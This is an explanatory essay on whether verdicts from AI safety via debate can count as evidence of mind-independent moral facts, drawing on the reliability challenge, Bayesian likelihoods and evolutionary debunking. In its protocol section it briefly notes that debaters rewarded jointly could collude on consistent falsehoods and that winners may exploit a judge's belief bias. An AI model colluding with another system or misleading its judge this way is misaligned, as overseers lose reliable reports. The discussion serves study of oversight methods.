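# Can AI debate verdicts on ethics be evidence of mind-independent moral facts?

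## What does it mean to read an AI debate verdict as evidence of a moral fact?

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides which wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. They hoped that the winning answer would usually be the true one, even when the debaters know far more than the judge.

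It is harder to say what it means for an answer to be true in ethics than in arithmetic or in describing a photograph. Many philosophers hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, and some of those philosophers add that moral facts have no effects. Suppose the debater who argues that people owe as much to a distant stranger as to a nearby one wins most of its debates. Someone who gives those verdicts a realist reading treats them as evidence of what people really owe, a moral fact that holds independently of the debate. But if moral facts have no effects, this fact played no part in producing the verdicts, and it is hard to see how they could be evidence of it.

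### The debate protocol

The simplest version of an AI debate has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states its answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses (the game is "zero-sum"), so each debater does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

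The verdict is the answer given by the debater the judge picks. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to choose the debater who "said the most useful true thing". Each debater chooses its own answer, so neither is forced to lie. Both may choose the same answer, but the debates of interest are those in which the answers conflict.

Training works by self-play, the technique behind the programs that mastered Go. Copies of one system debate each other repeatedly, and the system learns which answers and statements win. After training, a user can take the answer from the second step and skip the argument, because the system has learned to give answers it could defend.

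AI debate rewards a debater only for winning. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but concluded that this seems to make matters worse. No one can define honesty for the system in advance, so the two debaters could settle on statements that are consistent with each other but false. When only one can win, each has an incentive to expose the other's false statements.

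However, Irving and Askell (2019) state in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the debaters are trained only to win, and that truth matters in their training only through the judge's opinion of it. The 2018 proposal therefore relies on its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", for debate to favour truth. If this is so, a debater with a false answer has a harder job than an equally skilled opponent and will tend to lose, so the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. More exactly, Irving and colleagues hope that this holds at every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing strategy alone. They do not present the central claim as a theorem. Whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the judge as much as on the debaters, since a refutation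 only works if the judge can recognise it as one.

### From a hard question to an end-point judgement

A debate can help a weak judge because the judge does not have to survey the whole subject. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bali wins. The judge may have felt sure at each earlier stage and been missing something each time, so the judge's confidence is not a reason to stop. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

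The possible points and counterpoints form a branching tree, far too large for the judge to read. One debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are good at foreseeing which lines of argument win, the path they take is some evidence of how the other paths would have gone. For example, Alice would have attacked Bali on its heat or its cost if she had thought those attacks were stronger.

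An example from arithmetic shows the narrowing clearly. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some enormous number, which is more than any judge could count. The protocol can require her to also state how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one of the two halves is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. Alice then has to split that half, and Bob picks again, until the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. This last question is an end-point judgement, meaning a simple question at which a debate stops and which the judge answers without further argument.

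Irving and colleagues also give a formal version, in which the judge is a function H that takes the question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. In a debate of two statements, Alice picks x to get a yes and Bob picks y to get a no. With perfect play Alice wins exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when she has some statement x such that no reply y from Bob turns the judge to no. Longer debates add further alternations of "there is" and "for all". With enough of them, a judge who can run only quick checks (a polynomial-time algorithm, in the jargon) can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in any competitive game of limited length. A judge who checks one system's argument with no opponent present reaches only the class NP, which computer scientists believe to be smaller.

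The formula also shows that the result depends on H, which judges the end of every path. As Irving and colleagues acknowledge, H has limited powers but makes no errors in the model. The correctness of debate's answer to the original question comes entirely from the correctness of H's judgements.

Some debates are settled by something outside the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. The players may lie, but each may also show the judge one pixel of the picture, which they cannot fake. Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob, who has to lie, says it is a blade of grass. They argue over smaller and smaller rectangles until a single pixel decides it. Without such a check, there is no point in arguing. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge never will, nothing they say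 can tell the judge which way it fell.

Value questions can be narrowed too. In a talk at the 2018 EA Global conference in London, Amanda Askell took the question of what humans want, which is too large to answer directly, and picked out a small part of it: is it better to save someone twenty minutes or ten? Anyone can answer that, but the judge has to rely on her own sense of what is better, because there is no pixel to check.

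### What the proposers claim about values

Irving and colleagues grant that a reader could believe in debate for questions about cats and dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions, and they ask whether argument can move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. People also tend to judge an argument much more by whether it agrees with their beliefs than by whether it is valid, which psychologists call belief bias. The paper lists possible remedies, including majority votes, training for judges, and finding out which questions people judge badly. Both the paper and OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the method, leave experiments on moral questions with biased judges to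 future work.

Irving and Askell go further and set the realist question aside. They distinguish training a system to find actions that people consider good from training it to find actions that are good in some objective sense, and they describe the second kind of goodness as "not yet available as a target for AI training". Their target is roughly what people would answer if they were unbiased, had all the relevant knowledge and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium.

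The choice of target changes what it means for a moral sentiment to be wrong. For Irving and Askell, a sentiment is wrong if the judge would drop it after enough reflection. On the realist reading, it is wrong if it fails to match the moral facts, even though the judge might never drop it. The realist reading therefore adds to their proposal, and anyone who adopts it must give an argument that Irving and Askell did not need.

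### Moral facts that cause nothing

Philosophers use "moral realism" in a wider and a narrower sense. In the wider sense, a realist is anyone who thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026) treats this as the common ground. The narrower sense adds that these facts do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them. The realist reading of a verdict needs the narrower sense.

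The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates mind-independence with a diamond, which would still be made of carbon if everybody thought otherwise. Its monetary value, by contrast, would rise if everybody came to think it was worth more. A moral realist holds that the wrongness of cruelty, like the diamond's composition, does not depend on what people think. Dancy (2011) argues in *Moral realism* that people cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is right, any more than they can make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is safe. He adds that careful and honest thought does not guarantee the right answer. A judge could therefore reach the wrong verdict even after a well-run debate.

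Mind-independence in this sense requires that an act's wrongness not depend on anyone's opinion. Moral facts can still involve minds, since whether an act was cruel depends in part on whether somebody suffered. On the philosopher Terence Cuneo's rough definition, a fact is independent of people's stances only if its full metaphysical account leaves out their hypothetical attitudes as well as their actual ones. So a conclusion is not a moral fact in the realist's sense just because the judge would reach it after endless reflection, even if it happens to match one.

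A fact is causally inert if it has no effects. A fever is not causally inert, since it raises the reading on a thermometer. Suppose a thief takes a woman's money. She gets angry and calls the police, and a witness comes to believe that the thief did wrong. If moral facts are causally inert, then the taking of the money and the way people react to theft fully explain these events, and the wrongness of the theft contributes nothing to them.

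Not every realist accepts this. Some identify moral facts with natural ones, and some argue that moral facts explain events in an ordinary way. They say that Hitler acted as he did because he was depraved, and would not have done so otherwise. For these realists, a verdict might be evidence of a moral fact much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. The realist reading is hardest to defend for those who hold that moral facts are both mind-independent and causally inert.

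Constructivists about ethics avoid the difficulty because they think that a properly conducted debate makes its outcome correct, and that no moral fact exists before the debate that the verdict could get wrong.

### A debate about distance

Let C be the claim that distance does not lessen the duty to save a stranger when doing so requires only a modest sacrifice. If C is true, then other things being equal, a person has just as strong a duty to save a stranger on another continent as to save one close by. Alice argues for C and Bob argues against it. Their debate centers on the case of a drowning child, which the philosopher Peter Singer made famous.

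Bob argues that people ordinarily think it monstrous to let a child drown in a pond to keep your shoes dry, but at worst a little selfish to buy the shoes and send nothing to a clinic abroad. Alice replies that the cases differ in more than distance, since the bystander at the pond knows her help will work and nobody else is there to give it. Bob says this supports him, because money sent abroad often does no good. That is a factual claim, and Alice answers it by pointing to the clinic's records, which the judge can look up. Bob then drops the point.

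Alice then describes a case without the other differences. A woman sees on a screen that a child is drowning on another continent. If she presses a button, a machine will lower a float to the child and charge her the price of a pair of shoes. The float always works, and no one else is watching. Bob answers that her duty is still weaker than the bystander's because the child is far away.

So Alice asks whether distance alone matters, using a case where the distances are short. A walker comes upon a child drowning in a pond, either two or twenty metres from the bank. A float by the water is sure to save the child at either distance, but the walker must ruin her shoes to reach it. Alice argues that if the extra eighteen metres don't weaken the walker's duty, Bob needs a reason why several thousand kilometres should. Every reason he can think of is a difference she has already removed. He therefore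 rests his case on the claim that the walker's duty is slightly weaker at twenty metres.

After both debaters stop, the judge pictures the child drowning nearby, and it seems to her that the walker must help and that a few metres are no excuse. This is an intuition, a judgement that seems true to someone who has not inferred it from other beliefs. She declares Alice the winner, so the verdict is C.

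A more skilled Bob might have granted that distance makes no difference across a pond but maintained that the duty begins to fade somewhere further off. Alice would then press him to say where, and the judge would have to use intuition again to judge a new pair of cases. The arguments dealt with the clinic's records and whether anyone else was there to help, but they gave the judge nothing like a pixel that she could check instead of relying on her sense that the walker must save the child.

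### When a verdict counts as evidence

A verdict is evidence for a claim if the verdict is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable. If V is a verdict for C, the ratio is

P(V | C) / P(V | not C),

the probability that Alice wins if C is true, divided by the probability that she wins if C is false. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a reasonable person should assign to C once she has seen the verdict:

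P(C | V) = P(V | C) P(C) / [P(V | C) P(C) + P(V | not C) P(not C)].

Suppose she gives C a probability of 0.5 before the debate, and that Alice wins with probability 0.8 if C is true and 0.3 if C is false. Alice's win then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 and raises the probability of C to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 0.73, which is modest support. If Bob had won, the probability of C would have fallen to about 0.22.

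Now suppose that Alice wins with probability 0.8 whether C is true or false. The ratio is then 1, and the probability of C stays at 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.40) = 0.5. Repeating the debate does not change this, because 800 wins in 1,000 debates would be just as probable if C were false as if it were true. An observer learns that Alice's side of the question persuades this sort of judge, but learns nothing about distance and duty.

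So a side's win rate is a poor guide to how strong its wins are as evidence. A debater who won only 10% of the time when right, but 1% of the time when wrong, would supply far better evidence with each win. Its likelihood ratio would be 10, enough to raise C from 0.5 to about 0.91.

Someone who is unsure about C can consider the second probability in the ratio, how likely the verdict is if C is false, without imagining a different morality. This matters because many realists think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, which makes it hard to imagine a world where C is false if it is in fact true. Similarly, a person who has forgotten what 17 times 23 is can sensibly ask how likely a cheap calculator is to display 391 if that is the right answer, and how likely if it is not, even though the product could not have been different.

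In most subjects, it is easy to explain why the two probabilities differ. If the hidden picture shows a cat, the picture fixes the colour of the pixel that the judge will see, and a debater who says "dog" has to explain that colour away. In informal play of the game, the honest side usually won. Facts about what people want work similarly. Askell imagines two systems debating which bicycle she should buy. One recommends a red road bike because it is easier to ride on the local hills, which matters more to her than saving a hundred dollars on the other bike. The argument persuades her because she cares about the hills. The verdict is evidence of her preference because that preference helps cause it.

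The verdict on distance can therefore serve as evidence about the judge. It indicates what she cares about, and perhaps what she would conclude if she had longer to think. On the realist reading, it is also evidence of a mind-independent moral fact. But the judge's intuition about the walker was caused by things like her upbringing and how vividly she pictured the child. If moral facts are causally inert, the truth of C was not one of those causes. It did not shape Alice's arguments either, because Alice learned to argue by finding out what judges accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral realism reports that critics conclude people would have believed just what they do whatever the moral facts were, and even if there were none. If the critics are right, and Alice wins with probability 0.8 when C is true, she also wins with probability 0.8 when C is false.

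Inertness alone does not prove them right, since two things can be correlated without either causing the other. Enoch (2010), himself a realist, accepts in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* that realists must explain the correlation between people's normative beliefs and the independent normative truths, and argues that they can. But anyone who assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 to the verdict on distance should be able to explain the difference. Whether or not distance lessens the duty, the judge has the same upbringing and feels the same horror at the drowning child, and Alice has had the same training. Why expect Alice to win any less often if distance does lessen the duty?

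## Why must a realist explain the match between moral beliefs and moral facts?

The reliability challenge is the demand to explain why beliefs in some domain are mostly true when the facts in that domain cannot cause them. It is also called the Benacerraf-Field challenge, after Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field, who gave it its two main forms. Philosophers of mathematics faced it before moral philosophers did. On the usual view, numbers have no location and no effects, yet mathematicians seem to know a great deal about them.

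### Knowing about numbers

Benacerraf (1973), in *Mathematical Truth*, compares the sentences "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17". (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 is the sum of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 14.) The sentences seem to have the same grammar, so he thinks they should be true in the same way. The first is true because of how certain cities are related to New York, so the second should be true because of how certain numbers are related to 17.

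Benacerraf also favours a causal theory of knowledge. If Hermione knows that the black object in her hand is a truffle, then the fact that it is a truffle must help cause her belief in a suitable way. People rely on something like this theory when they doubt that someone knows what she claims to know because she was never in contact with anything she could have learned it from. But nobody is in contact with numbers, so if the causal theory is right, it is hard to see how anyone knows that there are three perfect numbers above 17.

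Benacerraf accepts that proofs explain how mathematicians come to agree, but thinks there must still be a link between a sentence being provable and its being true of the numbers. The logician Kurt Gödel proposed a faculty of mathematical intuition that resembles perception, because the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". Benacerraf replies that Gödel does not describe any link between this faculty and the sets, whereas scientists can at least begin to explain how sight connects people to trees. The judge in the debate about distance is in a similar position to Gödel. She has a strong intuition that the walker must save the child, but the strength of an intuition does not explain how it is connected to what the walker owes.

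Few philosophers still accept the causal theory. Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, gives the example of a person who sees a pot of water on a stove and knows that it will boil, although the future boiling cannot have caused her belief. Alvin Goldman, who originated the theory, could allow for this because the hot stove causes both the belief and the boiling. But Clarke-Doane (2016) points out in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* that Goldman meant the theory to cover only empirical knowledge and never applied it to mathematics. A realist could reasonably ignore the challenge if it needed the causal theory.

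### Field's version

In *Realism, Mathematics, and Modality* (1989), Field restated the challenge without relying on any theory of what knowledge requires. He grants that numbers exist, that the standard theories describe them correctly, and that people may have good reasons to believe those theories. He then asks for an explanation of a correlation: the mathematical statements that mathematicians accept are, by and large, true. If explaining this seems impossible in principle, he argues, that tends to undermine the beliefs, whatever reasons people had for holding them. Field compares the mathematician to someone whose beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are nearly all true though nothing connects her with it. He thinks we should accept such a story only as a last resort.

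Field's demand is modest. The believer need not have the explanation yet, since people were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone knew how eyes work. The explanation also doesn't have to convince a sceptic. The scientific account of eyesight relies on observations people made with their eyes, so it would not persuade someone who thinks she is a brain in a vat. Field asks whether a mathematical realist can meet even this demand.

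Clarke-Doane also notes that the difficulty arises because mathematical truths are supposed to be independent of human minds and languages, not because numbers are strange objects. The same difficulty can therefore arise in ethics even if there is no such object as wrongness.

### The argument about verdicts

Enoch applied the challenge to ethics in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, quotes him as saying that realists seem committed to an "unexplained striking correlation" between people's normative judgements and the normative truths. Schechter bases his version on the general rule that it counts against a theory if it treats a striking phenomenon within its scope as an accident. He argues that the challenge needs no premise about evolution, as does Klenk in *Old Wine in New Bottles* (2017).

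This challenge is easy to confuse with an older one from Gilbert Harman. Harman argued that a physicist needs protons to explain the trail she sees in a cloud chamber, but that nobody needs moral facts to explain why a passer-by who sees children setting fire to a cat thinks it wrong. He concluded that we have reason to doubt that belief in moral facts is justified. Clarke-Doane's *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* separates the demand to justify beliefs from the demand to explain their reliability. A realist who faces only the second demand may use moral claims in her answer, because Field's version of it grants that they are true.

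Baras (2017), in *Our Reliability Is in Principle Explainable*, reconstructs the challenge as a numbered argument, though he thinks realists can answer it. Adapted to AI debate, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, and moral facts have no effects.
2. Neither a debate nor its verdict makes a moral claim true.
3. Verdicts on moral questions tend to match the moral truths.
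4. This match is striking.
5. If moral facts do not produce verdicts and verdicts do not produce moral facts, the match seems impossible to explain.
6. If a view implies a striking correlation that seems impossible to explain, that is a strong reason to reject the view.
7. There is therefore a strong reason to reject at least one of the first three claims.

A constructivist gives up the second claim, and someone who thinks moral facts have effects gives up part of the first. Enoch keeps all three but thinks a further factor can explain the match by accounting for both the beliefs and the truths.

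The third claim is much easier to give up here than in Baras's original argument, where it concerns people's moral beliefs as a whole. Few people could accept that their moral beliefs are no more accurate than chance, but nobody has to trust a debate between two machines. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to the realist reading of verdicts than to moral realism. Still, the judge decided the debate about distance by an intuition she might just as easily have had without the debate. If she distrusts the verdict because nothing explains why it would match the moral facts, she has the same reason to distrust the intuition.

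Whether a realist can explain the match depends largely on what counts as explaining it. Philosophers have tried to define this in terms of causation, sensitivity, modal safety and explanation itself.

### Causal connection and sensitivity

If an explanation must trace a causal path from the fact to the belief, a realist who thinks moral facts are causally inert cannot give one. But demanding such a path brings back the causal requirement that Field wanted to avoid. Allowing indirect paths through a common cause, as Goldman did, makes the requirement too weak to separate good beliefs from lucky ones. Lutz points out that the Big Bang is a cause of everything, so every belief has an indirect causal connection with every fact that has a cause.

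A person's belief is sensitive if they would not hold it if it were false. In the hidden-picture game, the judge's belief that the picture shows a cat is sensitive if the pixel would have been a different colour, and she would have said "dog", if the picture had shown a dog. Field often puts his challenge in terms of sensitivity, worrying that people would have had the same mathematical beliefs even if the mathematical truths had been different.

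However, many philosophers think that basic moral truths, like mathematical ones, are necessary, meaning that they could not have been false. Suppose C, the claim that distance does not lessen the duty to save a stranger, is such a truth. Then there is no possible situation in which C is false, so on the standard theory of conditionals, "if C were false, the judge would not believe it" is automatically true. The judge's belief in C is therefore sensitive, and so is everyone else's. If a man tosses a coin and concludes from it that 1,009 is prime, his belief is sensitive too, because 1,009 is necessarily prime.

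A critic could reject the standard theory. Field observes that it seems informative to say what would follow if some axiom of set theory were false, even if the axiom is necessary. Similarly, we can ask what the judge would have believed if distance did lessen the duty, and the natural answer is that she would still have believed C. But Clarke-Doane argues that this test undermines too many beliefs. Some philosophers deny that atoms arranged in the shape of a car ever make up a further object, a car. If they were right, drivers would still believe in cars, so the test would also undermine a driver's belief that she is sitting in one. Sensitivity is therefore too easy to satisfy if we accept the standard theory and too hard if we reject it.

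This result covers only basic moral truths. Whether a particular donor ought to send money to the clinic abroad also depends on whether the clinic does any good, and that could easily have been different. If the clinic were a fraud, its records might have shown it, Bob would have argued this, and the judge might have decided against the donation. Debate can make such a verdict sensitive to the facts about the clinic, but it doesn't do the same for the moral principle the judge applies.

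### Modal safety

A belief is modally safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. A true belief can fail this test because the truth could easily have been different while the belief stayed the same, as when someone reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. It can also fail because the person could easily have believed something else, as when someone guesses. If basic moral truths are necessary, they could not have been different. So if C is true, the judge's belief in it is modally safe as long as she could not easily have believed something else.

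Critics of realism often argue that people were bound to have certain core moral beliefs, such as that it is bad to kill one's children, whether or not those beliefs are true. Clarke-Doane argues that this claim partly supports the modal safety of those beliefs, because if people were bound to have them and they are true, the beliefs could not easily have been false.

Researchers can test the part of modal safety that concerns the judge. They can repeat the debate about distance with other judges, reverse the order of speaking, reword the question or retrain the debaters. If C wins nearly every time and is true, the verdict is modally safe. But if C is false, it is necessarily false, and the same stability means the judges could hardly have avoided the mistake. Clarke-Doane accepts a similar limit. He says a theologian might show that her doctrines are necessary if true, and that she could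 not easily have believed otherwise, without showing that they are true or that she has any reason to believe them. His own argument starts from Field's concession that the beliefs in question are true. An observer who gives C a probability of 0.5 cannot assume that.

Clarke-Doane also discusses a machine that sorts sentences of logic into valid and invalid. Independent checks have confirmed all its outputs except the last five, which are all "valid". A user accepts those five, then learns that the machine was stuck on "valid". If the five sentences are valid, they are necessarily valid, and the stuck machine could not easily have given a different answer. Yet what she learns clearly undermines her beliefs. Clarke-Doane argues that this is because the machine could easily have been given an invalid sentence instead, and would have labelled that valid too. Her beliefs of this kind are therefore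 not modally safe, even if none of the five could easily have been false.

The same can happen with a judge. Suppose she always sides with whoever argues for the more demanding duty. Her verdict for C is very stable, but she would also have said yes if asked whether people must give away everything they own. Researchers therefore need to know how she decides a range of questions, and which questions belong in that range. Clarke-Doane concedes that his position depends on some principled way of sorting beliefs into kinds.

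### What "if the claim is false" can mean

Modal safety does not give us the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a verdict for C if C is true divided by its probability if C is false. If C is a necessary truth, it may be unclear what the second probability is.

Clarke-Doane distinguishes objective probability, which belongs to the world, from epistemic probability, which concerns how confident someone's evidence entitles her to be. If C is a necessary truth, its objective probability is presumably 1 and that of its negation is 0. Writing V for a verdict in favour of C, the usual definition gives

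P(V | not C) = P(V and not C) / P(not C) = 0 / 0,

which has no value. Nor does objective probability reveal an unlikely coincidence. If the judge was almost certain to believe C, and C could not have been false, then the probability that she would believe something true was also close to 1.

The likelihood ratio must therefore use epistemic probabilities. Someone who is unsure about C can give "not C" a probability of 0.5 even if it is impossible. She supposes that distance does lessen the duty, and always has, and asks what verdict she should expect.

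The owner of a cheap calculator can do the same for 17 times 23 if she works out a hundred other products by hand and finds that the calculator gets 98 of them right. She then has reason to expect it to show 391 if that is the answer, and to be surprised by 391 if it isn't. For the debate about distance, she would need a comparable reason to expect fewer verdicts for C if C is false. If nothing she knows about the judge or the debaters gives her one, she should assign the verdicts the same probability whether C is true or false, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

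Clarke-Doane objects that an appeal to epistemic probability begs the question against the realist, because calling her moral beliefs probably false just means calling them unjustified, which is what Field's argument was meant to show. The objection is fair if the realist's beliefs start out justified, as Field allows. But someone observing a debate to find out whether C is true has no justified belief about C yet, so she needs a reason to treat the verdict as a guide.

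A realist could explain the judge's reliability by pointing to moral claims she is already confident about. If judges of this sort usually get those right, perhaps they get C right too. Schechter thinks a realist may use moral claims to explain reliability. But the calculator's owner checked it by a different method, long multiplication. The realist's other moral beliefs presumably rest on intuitions much like the judge's, so her check is more like comparing two calculators of the same make.

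### Does a belief need an explanation to survive?

Lutz argues that a belief can be sensitive and modally safe yet true only by accident. In Lutz's example, a stage magician hypnotises Connie so that whenever a bell rings she believes that methane is a compound of carbon and hydrogen. He picked the claim at random and thinks it false. The claim is necessarily true, and the bell never makes Connie believe anything else, so her belief is both sensitive and modally safe. But she is right by accident, because nothing about methane explains why she holds the belief.

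Lutz concludes that a person who knows a fact without inferring it must base her belief on an experience or other mental state that the fact directly explains. Someone who sees a cat on a mat meets this condition because the cat produces her visual experience. The condition does not apply to someone who knows that the water will boil, because she infers this from what she sees now. If Lutz is right, the judge's intuition about the walker cannot give her knowledge of a causally inert moral fact. This would be true even if something else explained both the intuition and the fact, because their connection would still be indirect.

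Lutz allows for knowledge that depends on the relations between concepts, such as the knowledge that bachelors are unmarried, because concepts are part of a person's thoughts. But C does not look like a truth of this sort. If Bob thinks that duty weakens with distance, he may be wrong, but he doesn't seem confused about the word "duty" the way someone who talks of married bachelors is confused about the word "bachelor".

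Clarke-Doane disagrees. He defends a principle he calls Modal Security, on which information undermines all of a person's beliefs of some kind only by giving her reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and modally safe. He asks why she should give up beliefs that could hardly have been false just because their truth does not explain why she holds them. *Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras 2020) defends the principle against six objections. A defender could say that Connie's belief is not modally safe, because the magician could easily have chosen a false sentence. Lutz answers that this concerns how Connie acquired her habit of belief, whereas modal safety concerns what the habit produces once she has it.

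Schechter makes two further criticisms of Modal Security. First, if nothing could explain why a person's beliefs are reliable, that may be a reason to doubt that they are reliable, and therefore that they are modally safe. Second, the principle makes it too easy to defend any belief that a person considers necessary and cannot help having. He regards the missing explanation as a strong reason against this form of realism, but one that other considerations might outweigh.

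Lutz doubts that a missing explanation by itself threatens anyone's moral knowledge. He compares it with another puzzle for realists, which is why two actions alike in every natural respect must also be alike morally. A realist who cannot explain this has a less satisfying theory, but that does not show that any particular moral belief is unjustified. A person can also know one fact about a subject even if most of their beliefs about it are false, as when someone who believes dozens of conspiracy theories about the Kennedy assassination still knows that Kennedy was shot.

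The reliability of the method that produces verdicts matters more than how many past verdicts happen to be true. A poor marksman can hit the target six times by luck, so someone who wants to predict the next shot needs to know how skilled the marksman is. Likewise, even if every verdict from AI debates so far has been true, an observer needs some reason to think that the procedure favours true moral claims.

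In *Explaining Our Moral Reliability*, Dogramaci (2016) argues that the demand for an explanation proves too much. As he states it, the demand is that nobody can rationally rely on a method if she has reason, all things considered, to believe that its reliability has no adequate explanation. Not every explanation is adequate. Suppose a realist explains the reliability of people's moral beliefs by saying that these beliefs favour life and that a morality that favours life is largely true. The second claim is itself moral, and it assumes the truth of most of the beliefs whose reliability she was supposed to explain.

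But Dogramaci finds the same circularity in induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about what no one has observed from what people have observed. Induction has worked well so far. To explain why it will also work tomorrow, one has to add that nature will continue as before. People believe this by induction, and its truth guarantees that most of their inductive conclusions are true. Since giving up induction would be absurd, he concludes that either people don't need to explain their reliability or a circular explanation is good enough. He thinks moral realism survives in both cases.

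Dogramaci's argument defends moral intuition better than it defends AI debate. People can hardly stop making predictions, and perhaps they can hardly stop relying on some of their moral intuitions, but they can easily decline to treat a new procedure's verdict as evidence. The argument may allow the judge to keep believing that the walker must save the child, but it gives an observer who doubts C no reason to expect Alice to win less often if C is false.

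### Mathematics, logic and pluralism

Schechter notes that realists about logic and mathematics face much the same challenge as realists about ethics. Hardly anyone wants to abandon realism about all three, so there may well be an answer, even if no one has found it. But an answer for mathematics might not carry over to ethics. Scientists use arithmetic in nearly every explanation they give, including explanations of why people believe what they do. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that people who believed that 2 + 3 = 4 would not have survived, because 2 + 3 = 5. Clarke-Doane calls this debatable, but it is at least clear how the truth of the sum could help explain why people believe it. It is harder to find such a role for an inert moral fact, such as the wrongness of a theft.

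Mathematicians have another answer, which Field himself accepts. According to mathematical pluralism, which Mark Balaguer defends, every consistent mathematical theory truly describes some mathematical objects. Clarke-Doane, in *Set-Theoretic Pluralism and the Benacerraf Problem*, describes the pluralist view that every consistent concept of set has objects that fit it. On this view, the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute, holds for some sets and fails for others. If pluralism is right, it is no mystery that mathematicians believe truths, because any consistent theory they might have come up with would have been true of some objects.

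Schechter describes a moral counterpart, on which wrongness is one of countless similar properties, one for every coherent way of judging actions, and none is privileged. A society that holds that it is wrong to cause gratuitous suffering "but not on Tuesdays" would then speak truly about the property it calls "wrong". This view makes it easy to explain why that society's moral beliefs, and everyone else's, are reliable, but it also implies that no coherent moral practice is more correct than another.

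Pluralism has a serious drawback because people have to act. Let duty* be something like duty, except that it weakens with distance. The pluralist can say that Alice is right about duty and Bob is right about duty*. But the woman who sees the drowning child on her screen must either press the button to save the child or keep her money. She cannot do both, whereas a mathematician can study both sets that satisfy the continuum hypothesis and sets that violate it. She wants to know whether to act on duty or duty*, and learning that both exist does not help her. If that question has a mind-independent answer, the realist must explain how anyone could reliably find it, which is the original challenge again. If it has none, no verdict can be evidence of one.

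### Realists who give moral facts causes and effects

Some realists avoid the challenge in this form because they think moral facts are natural facts with effects. For instance, an action's rightness might just be its doing the most to satisfy people's preferences. What people want affects what they say and do, which can affect what others believe about right and wrong. Schechter also mentions the view that an action is right if the agent's community would approve of it when fully informed. But on that view rightness depends on people's hypothetical attitudes, so it is not mind-independent in the sense the realist reading requires.

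Other naturalists think that moral facts are natural but cannot be reduced to other kinds of facts. Nicholas Sturgeon argues that slavery in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries was particularly bad, and that this helps to explain why widespread opposition arose then. A realist who believes in inert moral facts can reply that opponents were responding to the suffering slavery caused, and that its badness adds nothing to the explanation. Such a naturalist must answer by finding something that the badness explains and the suffering does not. The reductive naturalist does not have this problem, but has to show that moral words refer to preference satisfaction rather than some other natural property.

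Both must also explain how moral facts come to shape people's beliefs in the right way, and the debate about distance shows why this may be difficult. The judge only imagined the child drowning in the pond, so no child's wish to live could have caused her intuition. If the intuition reflects a natural moral fact, it must be because of what she learned from real cases, perhaps by seeing what happened to people whose needs others ignored. The naturalist has to show that such experience taught her to respond to what people want, and not just to how vividly she can picture them. Psychologists could investigate that, for example by varying only how vividly they describe the child.

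## What does the evolution of moral intuitions add to the challenge?

To meet the reliability challenge, realists must explain why moral beliefs match moral facts that cannot cause them. Evolutionary debunkers explain the beliefs without mentioning the moral facts. Roughly, they argue that people think they must look after their children because ancestors who felt that way left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not the belief was true.

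A debunking argument concludes that a belief loses its justification because of how it came about. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, gives the example of a man who says there are exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish in the oceans because he assumed the number was the same as the US trade deficit for 2011. Once we learn this, we can dismiss his figure without knowing the real one. Evolutionary debunkers hope to discredit moral beliefs in the same way, without first deciding which of them are true.

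### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against realism about evaluative truths in general, including truths about what is good or worth doing as well as what is morally right. Her first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgements people make. A realist must then either assert or deny that this influence is related to the mind-independent truths.

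If the realist denies any relation between natural selection and the evaluative truth, then selection pushed people's values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. There are a vast number of possible evaluative judgements, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the ones that helped our ancestors reproduce were also the true ones. So the realist should conclude that most of her evaluative judgements are probably false.

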